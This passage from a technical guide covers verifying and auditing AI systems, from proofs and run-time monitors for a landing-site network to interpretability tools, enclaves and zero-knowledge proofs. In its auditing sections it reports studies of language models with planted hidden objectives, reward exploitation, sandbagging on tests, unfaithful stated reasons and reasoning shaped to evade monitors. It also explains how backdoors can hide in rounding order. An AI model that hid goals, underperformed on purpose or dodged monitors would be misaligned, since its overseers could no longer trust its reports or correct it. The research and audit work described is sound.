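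Most proofs about image networks therefore establish a weaker property called local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same if the pixels of one photograph change by no more than a stated amount. In the transformer problems, each value could change by one brightness level out of 255.

For the survey aircraft, such a proof would show that very small pixel changes, like those that made AlexNet classify a school bus as an ostrich, cannot change the network's output, but only for the photographs the verifier chose. It would not cover the same hillside photographed at noon, when shadows change many pixels by dozens of levels. And if the network wrongly accepts a photograph of a quarry, a robustness proof shows that it also wrongly accepts every slightly altered copy.

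Some verification problems cover physical changes, such as a small movement of the camera. In MetaRoom, an indoor set of these problems, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 properties and found six violations. But one of the movements covered is only a hundredth of a millimetre, while a gliding aircraft's camera moves many metres between photographs.

Developers can train networks so that their properties are easier to prove, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that sort small pictures into ten classes. One network trained to withstand pixel changes of two brightness levels classified 84 percent of pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66 percent stayed correct under any such change. For a network trained to withstand eight levels, the figures were 57 and 35 percent. A developer of landing software would have to decide whether protection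 against small pixel changes is worth more mistakes on ordinary photographs.

A generator network can partly replace the missing formula. One set of problems in the competition involves a controller that uses camera images to keep an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Researchers trained a second network to produce the image from the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers that represent other variation in the scene, then joined it to the controller. The combined network has only four inputs, and α,β-CROWN settled all 60 properties.

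The survey aircraft's developer could try the same approach with a generator that produces an image from a given slope, ground cover and sun height. The verifier could then check whether the network accepts any slope between 8 and 30 degrees. A proof would cover every image that the generator can produce from those settings. If the generator had also learned from morning flights, its noon shadows might be wrong, and the proof would then cover unrealistic images. Someone would still have to compare the generated images with real ones.

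### From the proof to the program that flies

Most verification programs treat a network as a formula over exact real numbers, but the aircraft's computer rounds its calculations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that the deployed network differs mathematically from this formula because its results depend on the order in which the computer adds numbers. An attacker can exploit this to hide behaviour that appears only in some deployments.

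A simple sum shows how such a hidden switch could work:

100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000

In exact arithmetic, the answer is always 1. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, numbers of this size are 8 apart, so a computer that works from left to right loses the 1 and gets 0, while a computer that subtracts first gets 1. If the rest of the network accepts every site when this sum is 0, a proof about the exact formula would not reveal that flaw.

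Doing the proof with more precise arithmetic doesn't solve the problem, as the paper points out, because the aircraft's computer would still round. The developer needs to make that computer add numbers in a fixed order and calculate the largest error that rounding could cause. If that error is 0.01 and the network accepts sites that score 0.90 or more, the verifier should require a proof that the score stays below 0.89. Some researchers now work directly on guarantees for rounded arithmetic, as in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

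Rounding can also affect the verification program. Reluplex measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations if the error grew too large. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that these measures increased confidence in the answers but did not guarantee that they were correct.

Verification programs also contain ordinary bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 programs gave at least one incorrect or unsupported result in the main track. α,β-CROWN gave one, NeuralSAT gave 94, and Agate, an unfinished program, gave 955. Many of these may have been faulty counterexamples rather than false proofs. Agate's author, for instance, found a late bug in the code that prepared its counterexamples.

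The count of false proofs is probably too low. When two programs disagreed, the organisers accepted a claimed violation only if the program supplied an input that broke the property. A false proof could therefore go unnoticed if no other program found such an input. The competition includes some problems with known answers or deliberately hidden violations to make this less likely.

An outsider can easily confirm a violation by running the network on the reported input. A proof is harder to confirm because most programs report only that the property holds. Ladner and colleagues see requiring proofs that a separate program can check as a longer-term goal. Such proofs would be especially useful for programs like Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Vibecheck came second and had no incorrect results on record, but with a checkable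 proof, an outsider wouldn't need to trust the program or its authors, whether human or AI.

Until then, the audit trail should hold the property file, the hash of the network, the verification program's version and settings, and the program's answer. The verifier can repeat the check with a second program that uses a different method. If the two programs agree, a bug is less likely to have caused the result, though both may still ignore rounding in the aircraft's computer.

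### A monitor for slope and distance

For the survey aircraft, the developer can prove more about the final choice of site than about the network. A run-time monitor is a simpler component that checks a learned system's outputs during operation and overrides unsafe ones. It works like the separate rule-enforcing component Fasano and Silva recommend. On the survey aircraft, the network proposes a site, and the monitor checks it against laser scanner readings and the stored map before the aircraft commits to it.

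The limits must allow for errors in the measurements. A slope of 8 degrees rises 1.405 metres over a distance of 10 metres. If each laser height could be wrong by 5 centimetres, the true rise could be 10 centimetres more than the measured one. The monitor therefore has to reject any 10-metre stretch that appears to rise more than 1.305 metres, which corresponds to about 7.4 degrees. If the aircraft's position could be wrong by 5 metres and the map by 3, a site has to be at least 58 metres from the nearest mapped building to guarantee the required 50. The whole rule is:

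accept only if measured slope ≤ 7.4 degrees and mapped distance ≥ 58 metres

An engineer can test this rule completely. If the monitor receives slopes in tenths of a degree up to 90 and distances in whole metres up to 1,000, there are 901 × 1,001 = 901,901 combinations, and a computer can try them all in seconds. A few more tests can confirm that the monitor rejects a site when a reading is missing.

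The result is a guarantee that the network's weights can't affect. As long as every choice goes through the monitor and the measurements stay within their stated errors, the aircraft won't choose a measured stretch steeper than 8 degrees or a site within 50 metres of a mapped building. This remains true after retraining, and even if someone has tampered with the network. But the guarantee covers only what the scanner and the map can detect:

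| What is at the site | What the monitor receives | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A steep hillside at noon | A slope of 20 degrees | Rejected |
| A farmhouse on the map, 30 metres away | A distance of 30 metres | Rejected |
| Thick dust in the air | No usable laser reading | Rejected, even if the site is good |
| A new house that is missing from the map | A gentle slope; the nearest mapped building is 400 metres away | Accepted |
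| People having a picnic | A gentle slope and no building nearby | Accepted |
| A bog | A gentle slope and no building nearby | Accepted |
| A ditch that falls between two laser points | A gentle slope and no building nearby | Accepted |

The network has to catch the last four, and nobody has proved that it will. How much the monitor helps depends on which mistakes the network makes. Suppose the network wrongly accepts 1 percent of unsafe sites, and 90 percent of unsafe sites are too steep or too close to a mapped building. If its mistakes are spread evenly across the unsafe sites, the monitor catches nine out of ten, leaving an error rate of 0.1 percent. If all the sites it wrongly accepts are bogs, the rate stays at 1 percent. The verifier should therefore test the network separately on the hazards that the monitor can't detect.

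More sensors would shorten the list. A heat camera could pick out people, and a second laser pass could find the ditch. But recognising people would again take a learned network, which the developer couldn't test as completely as the slope rule.

A monitor can also reject too many sites. If it rejects every site on the network's list, the aircraft needs a fallback, such as the site with the gentlest measured slope among those far enough from buildings. The fallback has to be as simple as the main rule, or the developer has moved the hard problem into an unverified part. The verifier should also test how often the aircraft needs the fallback.

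### Checking a plan before anyone carries it out

When there is more time, people can check each output in much greater detail before using it. They then need to know only whether this plan is acceptable, regardless of what else the system might have produced.

*NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, 2026) describes two drives in December 2025 that Anthropic's Claude models planned. Rover planners normally choose a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and send them to Mars. For these drives, the models identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples from orbital photographs and slope data, then produced a continuous route with waypoints.

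Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables. Perseverance then drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

The number of variables doesn't measure how safe the route was. NASA JPL says the check was meant to ensure that the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software, which is a narrower claim than saying the ground would be safe to drive on. A simulation can show that the rover will accept a command and carry it out as expected, but if the terrain data omits a sharp rock, the simulation will too. The rover's own software also compares possible paths as it drives, which gives some protection against hazards that the plan missed.

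Both drives succeeded, but by the same calculation as for the landing tests, two successes rule out only failure rates above about 78 percent for such plans. The check before each drive is better evidence for that drive, and an audit trail could preserve it by recording the waypoints, the terrain data, the version of the digital twin and the limits for each variable.

The survey aircraft can't wait for a long simulation after its engine fails, but its operators could check landing sites before take-off. Surveyors would visit candidate fields, measure the slopes and look for wires, bogs and new houses. In an emergency, the aircraft would glide to the nearest approved field and use the network only if none was within reach.

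The number of landing fields needed depends on how low the aircraft flies. An aircraft that glides 10 metres forward for every metre it drops can reach a field 1,500 metres away if it starts at a height of 150 metres, but only 500 metres away if it starts at 50. Without wind or hills, about 17 evenly spaced fields would cover an area of 10 by 10 kilometres for flights at 150 metres. Flights at 50 metres would need about 154, and hill country may not have that many suitable fields. The operators would also have to check the fields again before later flights, since a farmer could put up a fence or move cattle in overnight.

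## Inspecting the model's internals and its stated reasons

The slope monitor and the surveyed fields protect people on the ground even if nobody knows how the network picks a site. If an auditor could read the network's decision logic directly, much of the tracing that fails for learned systems would become possible again. Researchers have built tools for this and tested them on models with deliberately planted faults. The tools sometimes find the fault, but they are far from fully explaining how a large network decides.

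### Probes, features and interventions

These tools work on activations, the numbers that a network's units output while it processes one input. The auditor therefore needs white-box access, or a developer who will run the tools for them.

A probe tests whether the activations contain information about a chosen concept. To look for slope in the landing-site network, the auditor collects photographs of ground that surveyors have measured, runs each one through the network and records the activations of one layer. A training program then fits a simple formula:

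probe score = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + v₃a₃ + … + c

The a's are activations, and the program adjusts the v's and c until the score is positive for steep ground and negative for gentle ground. If the formula also works on photographs that weren't used in the fitting, the layer contains information about slope.

Those separate photographs are essential because, with 512 activations, the formula can usually sort 300 photographs into any two groups, even groups chosen by tossing a coin. The photographs also need variety. If all the steep ones were taken in the early morning, the probe may be detecting shadows instead of steepness.

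A probe can find only the concepts an auditor thinks of. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a set of "features", then rebuilds the activations from those features. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so the autoencoder has many more features than the layer has units, and its training penalises it for using many at once:

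loss = rebuilding error + λ × sum of the feature values

A larger λ forces it to use fewer features. A layer with 512 activations might yield 8,000 features, with about 20 active for any one photograph. The auditor looks at the photographs that activate a feature most strongly and names it, for example, "long shadow" or "hay bale". Language models now write many of these names. A name is only a guess. The rebuilt activations also never match the originals exactly, so the features leave out some of what the network computes.

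In an intervention, the auditor changes the network's activations and observes the output. The auditor can save an activation from a noon photograph, insert it while the network processes a morning photograph, and see whether the score changes. With language models, researchers also use steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the activations. They might push the model towards honesty by adding the difference between its activations for honest and dishonest answers.

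### A concept can be present but unused

Suppose the landing-site network's last layer had only two units, with unit 1 responding to slope and unit 2 to shadow. The network calculates a site's score as 1 − 0.4 × (unit 2) and accepts the site if the score is at least 0.90.

| Photograph | Unit 1 (slope) | Unit 2 (shadow) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep hillside, morning | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.40 | Reject |
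| Steep hillside, noon | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.96 | Accept |
| Gentle meadow, morning | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.96 | Accept |

A probe would detect slope perfectly, because unit 1 always separates the hillside from the meadow. But the score doesn't depend on unit 1, which might be left over from the network's starting weights. The auditor can show this by intervening on the units in the first photograph. Lowering unit 1 to 0.2 leaves the score at 0.40, while lowering unit 2 to 0.1 raises it to 0.96.

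Interventions have limits too. Each result covers one input, and the altered activations may be a combination that no real photograph would produce. In a larger network, another group of units may do the same job, so changing one group has no visible effect even though it normally contributes.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested how much such tools help when the right answer is known. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of these facts. Some models also learned to give their true reasons, some learned to give false ones, and some got no training in giving reasons. An automated auditor saw ten decisions and the output of one tool, then predicted further decisions.

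| What the auditor had besides ten decisions | No training in reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% correct | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing, which maps how features affect one another | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

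Each figure is uncertain by about two percentage points. Relevance patching, the only tool in the table that helped in every column, is a gradient method. Gradient methods estimate how much the output would change if part of the input changed, so they work like an intervention that takes little computation.

Zhong and colleagues also examined why other tools failed, including one that translates a model's middle layers into words. Which fact a score described explained 47 percent of the variation in that tool's scores, and whether the hidden rule used the fact explained only another 2 percent. For relevance patching, the figures were 3 and 56 percent. The translation tool mostly showed that the model had registered the car's colour, whether or not colour affected the decision.

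Even the better method gave limited help. When the rule used four facts, the auditor was right only 57 to 61 percent of the time with any of these tools, not much better than guessing. These were small models with simple rules, so auditing a large model is probably harder.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code that picks a random number from 2 to 11. It described the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. The names "max" and "min" in the code had misled the model. When an AI agent changed them to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 attempts.

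The researchers collected many such experiments and asked another AI system to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve its predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool describes activations in ordinary sentences, but when an edit changed the behaviour, these descriptions stated the cause in only 0.6 percent of cases.

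The test did not allow interventions, because they would have come close to running the experiment itself. It therefore counts against reading activations, but not against changing them. It also suggests that an auditor who can rerun the system should try editing prompts before interpreting activations, since a complete investigation by edited prompts cost about $1 to $2.

### Blind tests with planted faults

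In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its training scored answers. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three found the objective. The team that failed could only query the model, while the others also had its weights and training data. This supports giving auditors more access, but one model and four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate.

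AuditBench repeats the exercise on 56 models with an automated auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and further training makes it less likely to admit the behaviour. The agent can chat with the model and use one extra tool. It then makes ten guesses at the behaviour, and a run succeeds if any of them is right.

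| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Another AI writes many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Another AI sets up many chats in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Another AI writes many opening words for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools uses the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average but helped in some cases. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from 1 of 16 runs to 8. A tool that only supplied the opening words of the model's answers raised successes to 15.

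Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and trained the model to hide it. Across all the tools, the success rate averaged 51.3 percent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent for the hardest. An auditor examining an unfamiliar model has no way to know which group it resembles.

AuditBench can't be used to measure a false alarm rate, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and nine wrong guesses carry no penalty. False alarms matter because they can waste the auditing agent's time. This happened when models were steered towards honesty, which often produced false confessions that the agent then pursued.

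*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could distinguish innocent language models from models that sandbag, or hide an ability during a test. A team at the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two sandbagged on some tests, and three were innocent but could have odd habits, such as double negatives. The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes for deception. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three innocent models. The probes had correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the odd habits also set them off.

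The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. This time they classified two of the five correctly, which is still worse than chance. Retraining was more useful for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. After training on a single correct answer, the sandbagging models performed at their full ability, but some of the other models improved too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. That may not matter for a test of dangerous abilities, since the evaluator mainly needs to know what the model can do. The experiment covered too few models, and only one team of auditors, to establish a general error rate.

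Planted faults may also be poor stand-ins for natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues explain that narrow extra training often leaves activations for a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, such as a secret word, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. A natural fault usually depends on something that is in the input. If the landing-site network relies on shadows, a "shadow" feature in a morning photograph would look normal. Success rates on planted faults therefore probably overstate how well tools that read activations would find natural ones. The sandbagging exercise, however, may have been unusually hard, because a team of experts designed its models to mislead auditors.

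Companies already use such audits before release. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one for Claude Opus 4, which looked for hidden goals and excessive agreement with users, among other things. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so an automated auditor's conversations also need to look real. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) compared audit transcripts with real use. The audits' "realism win rate" rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent when the auditor had real instructions, tool definitions and code. A rate of 50 percent would mean that a judge couldn't tell the audits from real use.

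### Written reasoning as a separate record

An auditor can read a language model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought, without special tools, but cannot easily tell whether that reasoning includes what affected the answer.

Researchers test this with hints. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges that. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, cited in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint's influence 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

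Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied by kind of hint, and was 35.5 percent for hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9 percent for hints about the user's opinion. An auditor therefore can't apply a rate measured on one model to another model, or to a different kind of influence on the same model.

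The measurement is uncertain. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. The search can mistake a passing mention for an admission, so the 87.5 percent figure may be too high. The gap is still a good reason to log the full reasoning as well as the answer.

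Asking a model to explain itself afterwards may not help much. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. Neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after training on the same examples, so there was no sign that either could use inside knowledge of itself.

Newer models may also leave less evidence in their reasoning. In mid-2025, researchers including several from OpenAI called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported that the new model's reasoning revealed substantially less than earlier models' reasoning did to a monitor, a second AI model that reads the reasoning and looks for misbehaviour.

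Much of the decrease came from shorter reasoning, which was sometimes nearly empty. When OpenAI compared texts of similar length, the gap with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly closed for longer texts, though it remained in a few tests. In one set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

OpenAI also measured how well its models could control the form of their reasoning on request, for example by alternating capital and small letters. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. A model that can shape its reasoning this well might also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. When instructed to avoid detection in tests, Astra sometimes succeeded, but this doesn't show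 that it hides misbehaviour in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) nonetheless concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

Written reasoning is still worth keeping. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read it did substantially better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers. If a model does badly on a safety test, its reasoning may reveal whether it failed on purpose, even when its actions don't. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra can hide its reasoning for a difficult task inside unrelated text, so misbehaviour that requires long reasoning should be easier to catch than misbehaviour that requires none.

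In *Pando*, true reasons helped the auditor more than any other tool, while false ones left it slightly worse off than no reasons. The wording alone doesn't show whether a reason is true. These results suggest treating a stated reason as a hypothesis and testing it by replaying the decision without the factor it names. If a model writes that it plans to break a rule, that is a serious lead, but the absence of such a statement is only weak evidence that it will comply.

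### What an audit report can claim

Better tools may raise detection rates, but they can't remove every doubt. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions and for certain learning algorithms, a malicious trainer can plant behaviour that no efficient examination of the finished model will detect, even with access to its weights and training data. A verifier who arranges exact retraining can reduce this risk by choosing the random seed instead of accepting the developer's.

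An inspection can also miss faults in an honest developer's system. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems have a serious fault, and an inspection method finds the fault in 60 percent of them but wrongly flags 20 percent of the sound systems. These rates are invented, but they are more favorable than the results of the sandbagging exercise.

| | Faulty | Sound | Share that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 180 | 25 percent |
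| Not flagged | 40 | 720 | About 5 percent |

A clean inspection lowers the chance of a fault from 10 percent to about 5, which is useful but far from enough to certify the system. A flag raises the chance to only 25 percent, so the auditor has to confirm the fault before reporting it.

The auditor can estimate these rates by first trying the method on copies of the network, some with planted faults and some without. For the survey aircraft, two auditors could then report that they had spent 80 hours looking for reliance on shadows, pegs and hay bales, and that their method had found six of ten planted faults and wrongly flagged two of ten sound copies. If they found that the network relies on shadows, they should include the photographs that demonstrate it. Anyone with the network can run it on those photographs, so the finding holds even if the tool that led to it is unreliable.

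## Verifying a model whose weights must stay secret

To confirm a finding like that, an outsider needs a copy of the network, and many developers refuse to hand one over. The auditor also has a secret, the 2,995 photographs in the survey aircraft's test. An insurer who relies on the result may trust neither side. All three need a way to run the secret test on the secret weights and get a result the insurer can believe.

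### Testing under supervision

The simplest solution is to run the test with both sides in the room. The developer copies the weights onto a computer with no network connection, the auditor adds the photographs, and both watch the program produce a score. They then destroy the disk. For a network that fits on a memory stick, this could take a day and needs no special technology. The auditor can also investigate odd results and question the engineers.

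However, outsiders have only the word of the people present at the inspection, which is a serious problem between rival states. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, write that the ideal inspector would report only the conclusions, but that one all the major powers would trust is extremely difficult to find or create. They propose building the inspector into AI chips. A second processor in the same tamper-proof case would observe the main chip and sign statements about what it ran. The second processor would erase its secret keys if anyone tried to open the case. They expect early versions to compromise on security, but cloud companies already rent out machines with a simpler form of this protection.

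### Attestable Audits, step by step

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor that encrypts its memory and isolates a computation from the machine's owner. The hardware holds a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. When a program starts in the enclave, the hardware hashes the program and signs the hash with this key, producing a signed statement called an attestation. Anyone can check the signature with the chip maker's public key to find out which program is running on a remote machine.

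Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to test a model that the auditor never sees with questions that the developer never sees:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and the questions.
2. An enclave starts from a public software image and creates a pair of encryption keys. It publishes an attestation that covers the image and the public key.
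3. The developer and the auditor each check that the attested image is one they trust. The developer then encrypts the weights so that only the enclave can read them, and the auditor does the same with the test program and the questions.
4. The enclave hashes everything it received and runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area that keeps malicious code from interfering with the rest. The test program outputs one overall score.
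5. The hardware signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the weights, the test program and the questions, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
6. Once the model is in service, it runs in another enclave, which hashes the weights and stops if they differ from the audited ones. With each answer, the user receives a signed statement that links the model, its score, the question and the answer.

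Without the last step, a developer could have a harmless model audited and then serve a different one. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) adds that developers have their own reason to want such checks, which help protect a model against tampering by insiders.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which use ordinary processors instead of GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, with its weights rounded to 4 bits to save memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests.

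| | Enclave, 4-bit weights | Ordinary processor, 4-bit weights | GPU, 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

At these prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's summary compares the ordinary processor with the GPU. The enclave costs roughly twice as much as the ordinary processor because it needs a larger machine.

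Schnabl and colleagues estimate that GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues reported that such protection did not yet work for models spread across several GPUs, as the largest models are. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of GPUs would support such models.

The prototype is slow, but fast enough for many audits. If 2,995 questions need 100 tokens each, the enclave would take about 45 hours and cost $17, compared with 25 minutes and 36 cents on the GPU. The extra time and expense matter much more in step 6, where every user's question must go through an enclave. The survey aircraft's network is far smaller than a language model, so an enclave on an ordinary processor should handle its whole test easily.

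The 4-bit model did about as well on the ordinary processor, so the enclave did not cause the lower accuracy. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to the rounded weights and a limit on how much text the model could take in. Excluding answers that the scoring program could not read raises the enclave model's accuracy to 57.4 percent.

An enclave can also certify that it made the 4-bit version of a model from the full weights, so that a developer can have the 4-bit version audited and serve the full one. The certificate doesn't show that the two versions behave alike, so an auditor who needs a score for the full model has to test it directly.

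Outsiders still have to trust the maker of the hardware, here Amazon, because anyone with its signing key could forge an attestation. Researchers have also demonstrated physical attacks on this kind of hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on enclaves from several makers, so that each outsider can choose which attestation to believe. This makes forgery harder, but it also weakens secrecy, because an attacker who breaks any one enclave gets the weights and the questions.

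Anthropic has outlined a similar use of protected hardware, which it calls confidential inference, to guard model weights and users' data. It said the work was at too early a stage to predict specific features.

### What a zero-knowledge proof establishes

With a zero-knowledge proof, outsiders do not need to trust a chip maker. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, much like the sealed scoring rules, and then attaches a proof to each answer. For a model F, an input x and an output y, the proof establishes that:

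the developer knows weights W that match the commitment, and F(W, x) = y

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) explains how this lets an auditor confirm that an approved model produced a given answer from approved data, without learning anything else about the weights.

In outline, the developer's program rewrites the calculation as additions and multiplications of whole numbers. Other steps, such as replacing a negative total with zero, become lookups in a table of permitted inputs and outputs. The program then combines the rules for all these steps into an equation between two polynomials, which are formulas such as 3t² + t + 5. The two sides are the same polynomial exactly when every step is correct. Two different polynomials of degree d are equal at no more than d values of t.

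The developer has to commit to all the intermediate numbers before anyone chooses t at random. The verifier then checks the equation for that one value. If the degree is a million and t can take 2¹²⁴ values, a false calculation has less than one chance in 10³¹ of passing, so a single check can cover a very large number of steps.

The arithmetic also needs a safeguard against totals that grow too large. To keep the numbers small, the program starts again from zero when it reaches a chosen prime number, as a clock does at twelve. If the prime is 7, then 3 + 6 gives 2, so a cheat could pass off a total of 9 as 2. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and adds limits to every step so that no total can pass the prime unnoticed.

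The proof covers only a whole-number version of the model, which avoids differences in rounding between computers. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B, a language model, picked the same next token as the original in 86.3 percent of positions. Whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests. Because the proof does not apply to the original model, the developer has to test and serve the whole-number version.

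A zero-knowledge proof also does not hide the test photographs from the developer, who needs them to compute the scores. The auditor can withhold the photographs until the developer has committed to the weights. The developer then cannot train that version on them, but the auditor needs new photographs for the next version. An enclave avoids this problem.

Secure multi-party computation, in which several parties share a calculation and none sees all the data, can also keep inputs private. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe Priveri, a system that works this way and mixes in hidden check questions. But it requires parties who won't collude, and it detects cheating only with some probability.

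### How long a proof takes

Early proofs were slow. zkLLM (2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. Without a GPU, proofs are still slow even for small models. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a proof for 16 tokens of GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, took about 104 seconds on 32 processor threads. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, but its full-block measurements covered only miniature models, and its GPT-2 figures are partly extrapolated.

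The best results of 2026 used GPUs. On 2 November, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype it built with partners at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The table compares it with Sable, using figures from Solberg and from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
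| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times the GPU time | 41 to 50 times the time |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 on one | 19 seconds on one processor core |

The two systems ran on different GPUs, and each team used different inference software as its baseline, so the overhead ratios are only roughly comparable. Both systems are much faster than VerInf, an earlier system that took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same Llama model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Infobae also mentions the company Attestable, which reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on another model but has not published its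 code. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable labels its benchmarks as alpha results.

Solberg points out that each FlashProve proof normally checks only one token, the model's top choice to follow a text of up to 1,024 tokens. FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens per second therefore counts mostly input tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but it also accepts tokens that were not the model's top choice. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the reply stops.

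Ordinary replies often fail the stricter standard, which requires every token to match the model's top choice. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that researchers scored 192 replies from conventional software against FlashProve's model, which uses whole-number arithmetic, and none met that standard. The mismatches reflect the difference between the two kinds of arithmetic and don't show that anyone had substituted another model.

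One token is enough if the answer to each test question is "safe" or "unsafe". At the published speed, FlashProve could prove 2,995 such answers in about eight hours on one GPU, even if every question filled all 1,024 tokens. The proofs would take up 56 GB, and an outsider would need about 14 hours to check them on 24 threads. This is practical for an occasional audit, but few companies would pay 70 times the usual computing cost for every answer they serve. Scaramuzza and colleagues also conclude that full proofs are best suited to audits on demand.

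Infobae lists further limits. FlashProve works only with models that use just part of the network for each token, and it can't check replies that involve random choices. It hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and the time a proof takes might reveal something about the weights. The developer has to repeat the 39-minute preparation after about 16 million requests. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design without that cap, but it stores about 32 bytes per parameter, or roughly 13 terabytes for a model of this size.

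Sable is meant for models with public weights. Solberg calculates that repeated proofs would leak secret weights after about 20,000 of them.

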